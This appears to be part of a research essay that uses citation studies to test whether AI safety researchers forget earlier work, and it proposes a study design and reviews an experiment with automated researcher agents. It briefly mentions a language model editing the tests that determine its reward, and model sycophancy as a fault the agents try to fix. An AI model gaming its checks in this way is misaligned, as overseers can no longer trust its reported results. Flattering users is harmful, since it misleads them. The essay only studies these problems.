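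Chu and Evans found that a field's size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out a rival explanation based on age. They describe it in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. Researchers in a new field may try many directions before they settle on a fruitful set of central works, which then help the field grow. If age matters more than size, AI safety researchers may only now be settling which of the field's early works to keep citing.

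## Ideas used without a citation, and citations without use

Some of the surveys compared so far use ideas without citing the source, and some cite works that barely influenced them. Studies of other fields suggest that both are common enough to affect any comparison of reference lists.

### How a source disappears while its idea stays in use

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "obliteration by incorporation" for the loss of citations to an idea once everyone knows it. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, helped to popularise the term. For example, few papers on general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 article, but this doesn't mean that physicists have forgotten him. Merton considered such uncited use the highest form of acknowledgement, and he expected knowledgeable colleagues to recognise the debt without a reference.

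Newcomers can't be expected to recognise an old idea that appears without a citation, so they may think it is new or credit it to whoever mentioned it last. Many readers in AI safety are probably newcomers, since most of the field's conference papers are only a year or two old.

Only the text of a paper can show whether its authors use an idea they don't cite, so researchers who study obliteration search full texts.

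### Searching the text for a named idea

In *Mining full‐text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation* (2015), McCain searched the full text of economics, management and psychology journals from 1987 to 2011 for two terms connected with the economist Herbert Simon, then checked what authors cited for each. "Bounded rationality" is the idea that people decide with limited information and limited ability to process it, and "satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough.

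McCain's strict measure counts every paper that uses the phrase without citing Simon, while the lenient measure counts only papers that give no reference for it at all. For "bounded rationality" in economics, the strict figure was 82 per cent and the lenient figure 43 per cent, so about two-fifths of the papers cited somebody else. The searches also returned irrelevant papers. In psychology, 62 per cent of the articles found for "bounded rationality" had the phrase only in the title of a work in their bibliography.

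Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, automated the search for ideas used without a citation. They used an algorithm to group phrases and cited works into topics, based on the sentences around citations in about a million papers. A phrase became a topic's "catchphrase" if it referred to that topic more than 95 per cent of the time. A work became one of the topic's foundational papers if it received more than 5 per cent of the topic's citations. When a paper used a topic's catchphrase but cited none of the topic's foundational papers, they called this a hidden citation.

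They found 343 topics in physics with hidden citations. On average, a foundational paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, but a few extreme cases raise that average. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation has almost nine hidden citations for each ordinary one, while a typical topic with 5,000 ordinary citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones. The researchers call their figures for individual papers provisional.

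The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would cite its source fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years, and it was lower for topics that people mentioned more often. If researchers were forgetting earlier work, we would expect the ideas they seldom discuss to be lost first. Obliteration, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, instead removes citations to the ideas they discuss most.

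Around 60 per cent of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work which did cite the foundational paper, so a reader could still find the source in two steps. The intermediate work was often a review or a book, which is consistent with what McMahan and McFarland found about reviews.

### A trial with one AI safety term

Yudkowsky's phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" is distinctive enough for McCain's test. The sample is only two surveys, both known to contain the phrase. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's 2004 document of that name. Ji and colleagues cite only Søvik's 2022 publication for it. This counts as obliteration on the strict measure but not on the lenient one, because they do give a reference.

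The result is therefore one out of two or none out of two, depending on the measure. Two surveys are far too few to estimate a rate. If someone repeats the test on a proper sample, reporting both measures would be useful.

Many terms in AI safety would fail the test's first requirement, that a phrase point to one source. "Value learning", for example, is too general to count as a hidden citation of Dewey's 2011 paper. A search for "basic AI drives" would miss *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which repeats Omohundro's argument without using his title. The titles of early works are also an unreliable source of search phrases. For 79 per cent of the foundational papers that Meng and colleagues identified, the catchphrase is in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that other researchers usually supplied the name later. This method will undercount unacknowledged borrowing in a field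 that often renames its problems.

### Links between LessWrong posts

LessWrong records a pingback when one post links to another, which gives the forum a rough equivalent of a citation index. During the forum's Annual Review, Raemon, who works on the site, wanted to sort posts by pingbacks to find good ones that people had overlooked. The site couldn't do this, so Raemon queried its database, put the results for 2022 into a spreadsheet, and announced it in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023).

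The table shows the five posts with the most pingbacks and three lower down where the author's own links make more difference.

| Post | Author | All pingbacks | From other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 159 | 157 |
| "Simulators" | janus | 128 | 123 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | Nate Soares | 97 | 90 |
| "Without specific countermeasures…" | Ajeya Cotra | 84 | 84 |
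| "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 74 | 73 |
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | Alexander Turner | 63 | 46 |
| "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", part 3 | Steven Byrnes | 37 | 9 |
| "Notes on Resolve" | David Gross | 28 | 0 |

Turner wrote more than a quarter of the links to his own post, while Yudkowsky wrote about 1 per cent of the links to "AGI Ruin". An original count of links to the 99 posts with the most pingbacks found 2,479, of which 503 (20 per cent) came from the post's own author. Just over half of those 503 went to 15 posts, twelve from Byrnes's series and three by Gross. Writers of a series naturally link its parts together. Self-links make up 11 per cent of the links to the other 84 posts.

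If an author keeps linking to their own old post and building on it, and readers value the results, the old post was useful. But self-links show only what one person remembers, and the complaint about forgetting is about what other people know.

The links also measure something different from popularity. "How likely is deceptive alignment?" scored 101 in readers' votes and had 48 pingbacks, while "Let's think about slowing down AI" scored 522 and had only 18. Many readers evidently liked the second post without needing to refer to it later.

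The formal reference lists show little of this activity, because three of the four core lists are older than these posts and forum posts make up only a small part of the fourth. Ji and colleagues cite a 2022 post by Cotra, probably the one in the table, so at least one heavily linked post seems to have reached a survey. Forum writers also link to surveys. The 2022 overview of what everyone in technical alignment was doing had 24 pingbacks, all from people other than its author. A reader with only the formal lists would not know that forum members kept returning to a shared set of texts.

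Pingbacks share some faults with citations. A post from January 2022 had eleven more months to collect links than one from December, and writers are more likely to think of a widely read post. Raemon's main ranking adds up the vote scores of the linking posts, so a post can rank high because a few popular posts mention it. The ranking places "It's Probably Not Lithium", with five pingbacks, above "Latent Adversarial Training", with eleven. A post can also link to another to rebut it, as the title "Contra shard theory" suggests.

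The ranking covers posts from a single year, so it shows that forum writers in 2022 and 2023 remembered recent work. It doesn't show whether they still linked to Yudkowsky's or Armstrong's posts from a decade earlier, which is closer to what Gavin complained about.

### Copied references

Authors can also cite a work without having looked at it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints, such as the same wrong page number in many reference lists, to estimate how often this happens.

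Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example was a 1973 physics paper with 4,300 citations. The reference was misprinted in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. At least 151 authors had therefore repeated somebody else's mistake. If the other 45 had all consulted the original, 45/196 of these authors, or 23 per cent, would have read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a model in which each new author finds the reference in an existing paper and either checks the original or copies what is there, with a small chance of adding a new misprint. Versions of the model gave 22 and 17 per cent for the share of readers, and the researchers settled on about 20.

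They underestimate how easily two authors could make the same mistake independently. A four-digit page number can have one wrong digit in only 36 ways, not the 10,000 they give, because each of the four digits can change to nine others. Some of the repeats may therefore be coincidences, which would make the true share of readers higher, though coincidence could hardly produce the same misprint 78 times.

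The estimate also measures copying more than reading. Simkin and Roychowdhury count anyone who took the citation details from the original or from a reliable database as a reader, even if they never opened the paper. Someone who read the paper carefully but pasted the reference from a colleague's list would count as a non-reader. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare, but it's easy to imagine.

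*Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up to their paper, compares two earlier studies of repeated mistakes. One found copying in six cases out of seven, and the other, based on 148 papers, put it at 23 per cent. The lower figure rests on the assumption that everyone who copied used one well-known book, so it may miss people who copied from elsewhere.

The core lists contain no repeated misprints, but this is weak evidence that their authors didn't copy. About 4.6 per cent of the citations to the 1973 paper had a misprint. At that rate, the 2016 list would have about one misprint among the 22 works it shares with the 2018 list, so a copier would have had very little to repeat.

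### Citations meant to persuade

An author may know a work well and still cite it for reasons unrelated to its influence. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, call a citation "substantive" if the work influenced the author and "rhetorical" if it is meant to persuade readers. Authors cite rhetorically to give context, to lend a claim the prestige of a well-known name, or to satisfy a reviewer who asked for the reference. The practice has a poor reputation, and the journal *Nature Genetics* has warned that it will reject manuscripts containing such citations.

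Bao and Teplitskiy argue that banning rhetorical citations, which are citations to work that didn't influence the researchers citing it, could do harm. Like Chu and Evans, they think that readers who can't keep up with the literature turn to highly cited papers. If researchers cited only what had influenced them, those papers would get even more of the citations, which would then attract still more readers. Rhetorical citations spread attention across more papers because different authors need support for different claims.

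They tested this in a simulation. The simulated researchers choose papers that look good, read them, and cite the ones that turn out to be good enough to influence them. They then fill the rest of their reference lists with papers that support their argument. With this rhetorical citing switched on, citation counts matched quality more closely, citations were spread more evenly, and the set of cited papers changed faster. Longer reference lists strengthened these effects.

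This result comes from a model and depends on the assumption that authors differ in which papers they find useful for persuasion. If nearly everyone cited the same famous names, rhetorical citing would concentrate attention instead. Bao and Teplitskiy also treat fast turnover in reference lists as a sign of health, because better ideas can displace older ones. By that standard, the low overlap between the core lists might be good news. The standard is awkward for anyone worried about forgetting, though, because turnover helps a field drop weak ideas but doesn't preserve the reasons for dropping them.

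Rhetorical citations mostly add error to a count of surviving works. Amodei and colleagues mention Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper as history, yet it counts as much as a paper on which a whole section depends.

### References that language models invent or choose

Language models can produce references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for these among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match a database because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues took the failure rate before language models were widely used as a baseline and attributed the later excess to invented titles. They estimated about 147,000 invented references for 2025. In August of that year the rate was 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences.

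Peer review doesn't remove all invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one at three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent event. One reason readers miss them, according to *GhostCite* (2026), is that references follow a rigid format that a model can easily imitate. Someone who sorts entries by their printed venue, as in the counts above, would file an invented paper under a real conference without noticing.

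At the arXiv rate, a survey with 250 references would contain about one invented entry, which would barely affect its overlap with another list. The core lists are probably unaffected, since the latest dates from around April 2024 and the steepest rise in invented entries began in the middle of that year.

References that get a real paper's details wrong could distort a comparison more than invented ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates the two kinds, and cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in NeurIPS papers, of which 66 were total fabrications. If a model garbles the title of a real 2004 essay in a survey's reference list, a count by title would wrongly record the essay as uncited.

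The references that models get right may matter most. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the valid ones favour productive and highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers do. If models are the cause, surveys written with their help will tend to keep the famous early works and lose the obscure ones, and two such surveys could share more references without either author remembering more of the earlier work. But on arXiv, the affected papers came from researchers who had published 62 per cent less than others before 2023, and inexperienced researchers might favour famous names without a model's help. The study excluded non-academic sources, so it does not estimate this effect for the blogs and forum posts that matter so much in AI safety.

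### Dead links

A web source can stay in a reference list long after the page has gone. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* tested the links in articles from one online journal. At the last check, 6 per cent of the links in articles from 2004 no longer worked, compared with 52 per cent in articles from 1995. The study estimated the half-life of a link at ten years.

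More recent links may last longer. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) examined links to data and methods in research papers and found problems with around 15 per cent of those from 2011 and under 5 per cent of those from 2021. The two studies covered different kinds of page, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that the web has become more stable.

The 2018 list has 41 blogs, web pages, press articles and talks. If those links fail at the rates in the two studies, between 6 and 20 of them will be dead by 2028. A page can also stay online while its content changes. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes research on doctoral theses in which 23 per cent of the references had dead links and about half showed this kind of change. A reader who follows such a link may find a revised essay and never see the version the survey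 cited. The work would still count as cited, although its original text might survive only in a web archive.

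## How citation evidence could test the claim of lost memory

A work can drop out of later reference lists for many reasons, so comparing more lists is unlikely to show whether AI safety researchers forget their field's past, as Gavin and others complain they do. A more useful test is to work out what else should be true if they do, and then check. The predictions below rely on a paper's citing share, the percentage of relevant earlier works that it cites.

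| Prediction | What to compare | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers cite a smaller share of relevant earlier work than papers in a comparable field | Citing shares in the two fields | The shares are close enough to rule out a gap of a size fixed in advance |
| The shortfall is larger for work that first appeared on a forum | Citing shares for forum-born works and for other works relevant to the same safety papers | Authors cite forum-born works as often as the others |
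| Papers that miss earlier work repeat its results more often | How often papers with low and high citing shares repeat earlier results | Papers with low citing shares repeat results no more often than the rest |

Any one of these could fail without the others. If researchers in the comparison field cite just as little earlier work, AI safety researchers may still forget a lot, but no more than those researchers do. If authors cite forum posts as often as papers, moving posts to arXiv would do little to help researchers remember earlier work. And if papers that miss earlier work don't repeat it more often, researchers are forgetting that work, but this isn't leading to the reinvention that Juric and colleagues warned of.

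### What medical researchers measured

Medical researchers have tested a similar complaint about clinical trials, and their method offers a model. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) measured how many of the relevant earlier trials each new trial report cited. The study used 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, each of which pooled the results of at least four trials, and treated trials in the same meta-analysis as relevant to each other. This gave 1,523 trials from 1963 to 2004. Robinson and Goodman counted only earlier trials published more than a year before the new one, because they assumed that later researchers should have known about those (*Citation-amnesia paper published*, Science News).

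The median trial report cited 21 per cent of the earlier trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 46 per cent cited none of them (254) or only one (257). The cited trials included a median of only 24 per cent of the earlier patients, so authors don't seem to have favoured large trials. Citing the largest trials would have made the low share matter less, because those trials would have covered most of the patients.

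The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many were available. An author who always cites two relevant works cites 40 per cent of them when there are five and 10 per cent when there are 20. The share cited can therefore fall as a literature grows, even if nobody's citation habits change. Any comparison between fields has to use papers that had similar numbers of relevant works to cite.

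Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why authors didn't cite earlier trials. They acknowledged that authors might have considered uncited trials when planning their own, which is the medical equivalent of using an idea without citing it.

A 2005 study by Dean Fergusson and others came closer to showing the harm that forgetting is supposed to cause. They reviewed the trials of aprotinin, a drug for reducing bleeding, and added up the results in order of publication. Researchers had kept running trials on questions that earlier trials had already answered, and the median report cited 20 per cent of the trials before it. The third prediction describes this combination of neglect and repetition. But the study covers only one drug, and it shows only that the two occurred in the same literature. Showing that the researchers who cited the least earlier work also repeated the most would be stronger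 evidence.

The 2011 figures also reflect older citation practice. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, which covers 4,003 trials, reports that the proportion citing a systematic review rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 per cent since 2020. Citing one review can take the place of citing dozens of trials, so a low share of individual trials cited would be less worrying today.

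There is also no normal share of earlier work that papers cite. *Recent meta-analyses neglect previous systematic reviews and meta-analyses about the same topic* found that 52 meta-analyses of drug treatments cited 66 per cent of the 242 earlier ones on their topics. *The quality of research synthesis in surgery* found that reviews of keyhole surgery for bowel cancer cited on average 16 per cent of the existing reviews, and that a third cited none. The shares differ this much even between similar kinds of document in the same profession, so if AI safety papers turned out to cite 25 per cent of relevant earlier work, we couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the field was unusual.

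### Why relevance is harder to settle in AI safety

Robinson and Goodman could rely on meta-analysts to judge relevance, since they had already found the trials that gave the same treatment to patients with the same condition. Such trials address much the same question, but people can still disagree about which are relevant. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that meta-analysts take an inclusive view of the literature, which the people running trials might not share.

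For most questions in AI safety, nobody has compiled a list of the earlier work that a new paper should cite. A new paper might report, for example, that a language model edits the tests that determine its reward. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper describes a similar incentive in an idealised mathematical agent. Specialists might disagree about whether that paper is the origin of the problem or background that the new one could reasonably omit. The problem has also changed names, which makes it harder to find every paper that might belong on the list.

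Disagreement of this kind could produce a false result. Suppose authors in both fields cite 35 per cent of the relevant works. If two in every seven works listed for the safety papers are irrelevant and never cited, the measured share for safety falls to 25 per cent (35 × 5/7). The study would then report a gap of ten percentage points, caused entirely by the irrelevant works on the safety lists. Strict lists for safety and generous ones for the other field would hide a real gap in the same way.

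### A study design

Researchers should draw a random sample from all the safety papers of a given year, and set the rule for what counts as a safety paper without looking at references. They should compare the sample with papers from another young branch of machine learning that has grown about as fast, since growth alone changes how much old work a reference list contains. They would then pair each safety paper with one from that field that was published in the same year and, where possible, at the same conference, and that had about the same number of relevant earlier works.

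For each paper, two raters would independently list the relevant earlier works. They would read a copy with the reference list, related-work section and in-text citations removed, because raters who have seen the citations will tend to think of the same works. Raters should also say when they recognise a paper, so that the analysis can be repeated without that paper.

Medical research offers some practical guidance. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* (2022), by Andreasen, Nørgaard and colleagues, combined 21 studies of whether researchers justify new work with a systematic review. The share who did ranged from 16 to 87 per cent, with a mean of 42, and the studies differed widely in how they assessed the question. Researchers running a safety study should therefore register their rules before counting anything. To find the 21 studies, the team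 paired very experienced screeners with less experienced ones, and everybody first screened the same 50 publications and discussed the results. For a safety study, a sensible pair of raters would be someone who has read the forums for many years and someone who works in mainstream machine learning. The main result would use only the works that both raters listed, which guards against overlong lists.

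A more awkward problem is that raters cannot list a work that everyone has forgotten, so the study would miss the losses it is meant to detect. Raters should therefore search the literature as well as rely on memory. They could find many writings from before 2015 in the reference list of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and later forum articles in the dataset that Kirchner and colleagues built.

Citations also differ in depth. The drug meta-analyses cited 66 per cent of the earlier meta-analyses but described only 36 per cent and discussed 20 per cent. Scoring safety papers at the same three levels would show whether a paper only lists earlier work or also considers its arguments. The study should also record whether a paper cites a survey that includes the missing work, since a reader could then find that work through the survey.

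The best way to test the second prediction is to compare works relevant to the same paper. If a paper cites none of three relevant forum posts but two of three relevant conference papers, a general lack of diligence can't explain the difference. Subject matter still could, because forum posts are more often theoretical, so raters should compare arguments with arguments and experiments with experiments. A work with both a forum and an arXiv version counts as forum-born if the post came first, but such works should be reported separately, since people may have found them through the arXiv version.

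### Repetition and independent discovery

The third prediction is the hardest to test fairly. Another pair of raters would compare each paper's main result with the relevant earlier works and decide whether one of them already contains it. Some matches will be deliberate replications, which are useful and have nothing to do with forgetting. But if the study excludes every acknowledged repeat, most of the remaining repeats will be in papers that didn't cite the earlier work, so the prediction will come true by definition.

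To get around this, researchers could split each paper's relevant earlier works at random into two halves, then calculate the citing share from the first half and look for unacknowledged repeats only in the second. If authors who overlook earlier work in general are also more likely to repeat it, papers with low citing shares in the first half should have more unacknowledged repeats in the second.

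A matching result may also cause authors to say nothing about an earlier work they knew, because people have less to say about a work that reached the same conclusion. In the study of drug meta-analyses, the odds that authors described an earlier meta-analysis were much lower when its results agreed with their own (an odds ratio of 0.38).

Two teams can also reach the same result at about the same time, which isn't forgetting. The one-year rule from medicine deals with most such cases if researchers date every work from its first public version. For the remaining repeats, they could ask the authors whether and when they learned of the earlier work, and look for traces of it in the text, such as an unusual example that appears in both. Authors have some reason to misremember, so dated drafts and research proposals would be better evidence.

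A paper that repeats earlier work its authors didn't know about is a rediscovery. The earlier work may have been hard to find, or the idea may be one that any competent person would reach after a week on the problem, in which case remembering the earlier work would have saved only that week. Rediscovery happens in every field, so its rate among the comparison papers is needed here too.

### How many papers it would take

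Suppose that researchers read 40 papers from each field and find five relevant earlier works for each, which makes 200 chances to cite per field. The safety authors take 50 of them (25 per cent) and the others take 70 (35 per cent). If every citation were an independent event, the standard error of the ten-point gap would be

√(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) = 0.046,

and the 95 per cent margin would be 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. The gap would then lie between 1 and 19 points, which just excludes zero.

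But citations aren't independent, because an author who searched the literature thoroughly will cite most of the five works and one who didn't may cite none. If citations of works relevant to the same paper have a correlation of 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, and the margin rises by the square root of that, to about 12 points. The gap could then lie anywhere between −2 and 22 points. A study of this size would detect a true ten-point gap less than 40 per cent of the time.

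Listing more works per paper doesn't help much. With ten relevant works for each of the 40 papers, the margin is still 10.6 points, and at this correlation no number of works could bring it below 8.9. Doubling the number of papers instead brings it down to 8.5. Researchers would need about 120 papers per field to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap.

They would need about the same number to refute the first prediction, if they agree beforehand that a shortfall under ten points doesn't matter. Ruling out a shortfall of five points would take about 475 per field. A small study that finds no significant difference would not refute the prediction, although people would probably cite it as if it did. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate the real one before anyone chooses a sample size.

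### Material that already exists

In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety published a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers written since 2020. The language model Claude read, summarised and tagged the papers, so users can search by technique or dataset. The database would help raters find recent candidates they might otherwise miss.

The database would be a poor source for the random sample, though, because of how the compiler built it. Claude first gathered about 350 papers from searches and existing lists. The compiler then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and kept the 3,000 or so that Claude was confident were about AI safety. A safety paper that cited two or fewer of the starting papers could not get in by this route. Those papers are the most likely to miss earlier work, so a sample from the database would understate how often safety papers miss it.

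The method also leaves out most blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, as the compiler acknowledges, so it can't supply the works first published on forums that the second prediction needs. The compiler has since started work on adding them. The method covers nothing from before 2020. The 2,328 conference papers on AI safety described earlier would be a safer starting point for the sample, because their references played no part in the selection. Preprints and forum posts could come from a second sample.

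A registered study of research practice in the field is also under way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a plan to read at least 30 alignment papers, chosen at random from four areas: training on human feedback, safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. Two people will code each paper for five yes-or-no markers: whether it reports worst-case behaviour, releases its materials, cites independent verification, discusses remaining risks and reports its results completely.

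None of the markers records whether papers cite relevant earlier work. The closest is independent verification, meaning a replication, outside audit or external attack on the paper's central claim. Navaie coded ten papers alone in a pilot and found no independent verification in any of them. He concludes that such verification can't be common in alignment research. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own result when it is published, unless its authors arranged one, so a count of zero is partly to be expected. Searching for replications a few years after publication would be more informative.

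The finding bears on the third prediction in one way. If alignment researchers seldom check each other's results, an accidental repeat could provide an unplanned check. But this works only if somebody notices that the two results match, which again depends on knowing the earlier work.

Navaie's plan could easily be extended. It already includes the registration, random sampling and double coding that a study of memory needs, and a citing share could be added as a sixth measure. People other than the coders would have to list the relevant works first, because the coders see the full papers. But thirty papers would be far too few, and the four areas leave out theory.

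### An experiment with automated researchers

All the studies above are observational, so they can show that authors who miss earlier work do worse, but not why. Those authors may also be less experienced or have less time. An experiment would give some researchers access to earlier work and withhold it from others. The only such experiment found so far used AI agents in place of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would fix known faults in smaller language models.

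In the normal set-up, four agents first write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five others then propose methods, train the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and post their scores where the rest of the team can see them. For each test, the score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combine the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower total when results are uneven. A method that scores 40, 40 and 5 per cent on three tests has an ordinary average of 28 per cent but a geometric mean of 20. A method that brings no improvement on even one test gets a total of zero. They also disqualify methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities.

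They then removed parts of the set-up, with one run for each removal, on the task of reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

| Literature review | Internet | Shared results | Best score in the first 150 scored methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 23.3% |
| yes | yes | no | 17.1% |
| yes | no | yes | 29.4% |
| no | no | yes | 20.7% |

Without internet access, removing the literature review cut the best score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, as one would expect if access to earlier work helps. But agents with both the review and internet access scored only 23.3 per cent, about six points lower than those with the review alone. Chance is a likelier explanation for that gap than any harm from internet access. Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than the gaps between conditions, and they call the ordering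 suggestive.

More runs could fix this. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, excluding training hardware. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of ten points (a guess), about 21 runs with the review and 21 without would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, at a total cost of roughly $40,000.

Even a firm result would not settle the question about human researchers. Claude had presumably absorbed a good deal of the alignment literature in training, so agents without the review were missing a reminder of work they partly knew, whereas a newcomer may never have heard of a 2004 essay. The task also differed from much safety research because the agents could score an idea within the hour and drop it if it failed. Someone working on a theoretical argument about corrigibility can't test it that quickly, and might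 gain much more from learning why an earlier attempt failed.

The experiment also measured how well the methods worked, whereas the claim about memory concerns repetition. Access to the literature may have made the agents' work more alike. Across all the runs on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that Wei and others had published in 2023. This was informed reuse and may have been sensible, but a high score doesn't show that the agents avoided repeating earlier work.

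A trial with people would be slower but possible. For a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 safety researchers, paid them $150 an hour and gave them up to eight hours to propose a method. A new trial could recruit people the same way and give a randomly chosen half an annotated list of early work on their problem, including forum posts and failed attempts. Raters who didn't know who had received the list would judge how many proposals repeated work on it, and how many repeated an approach that had already failed.
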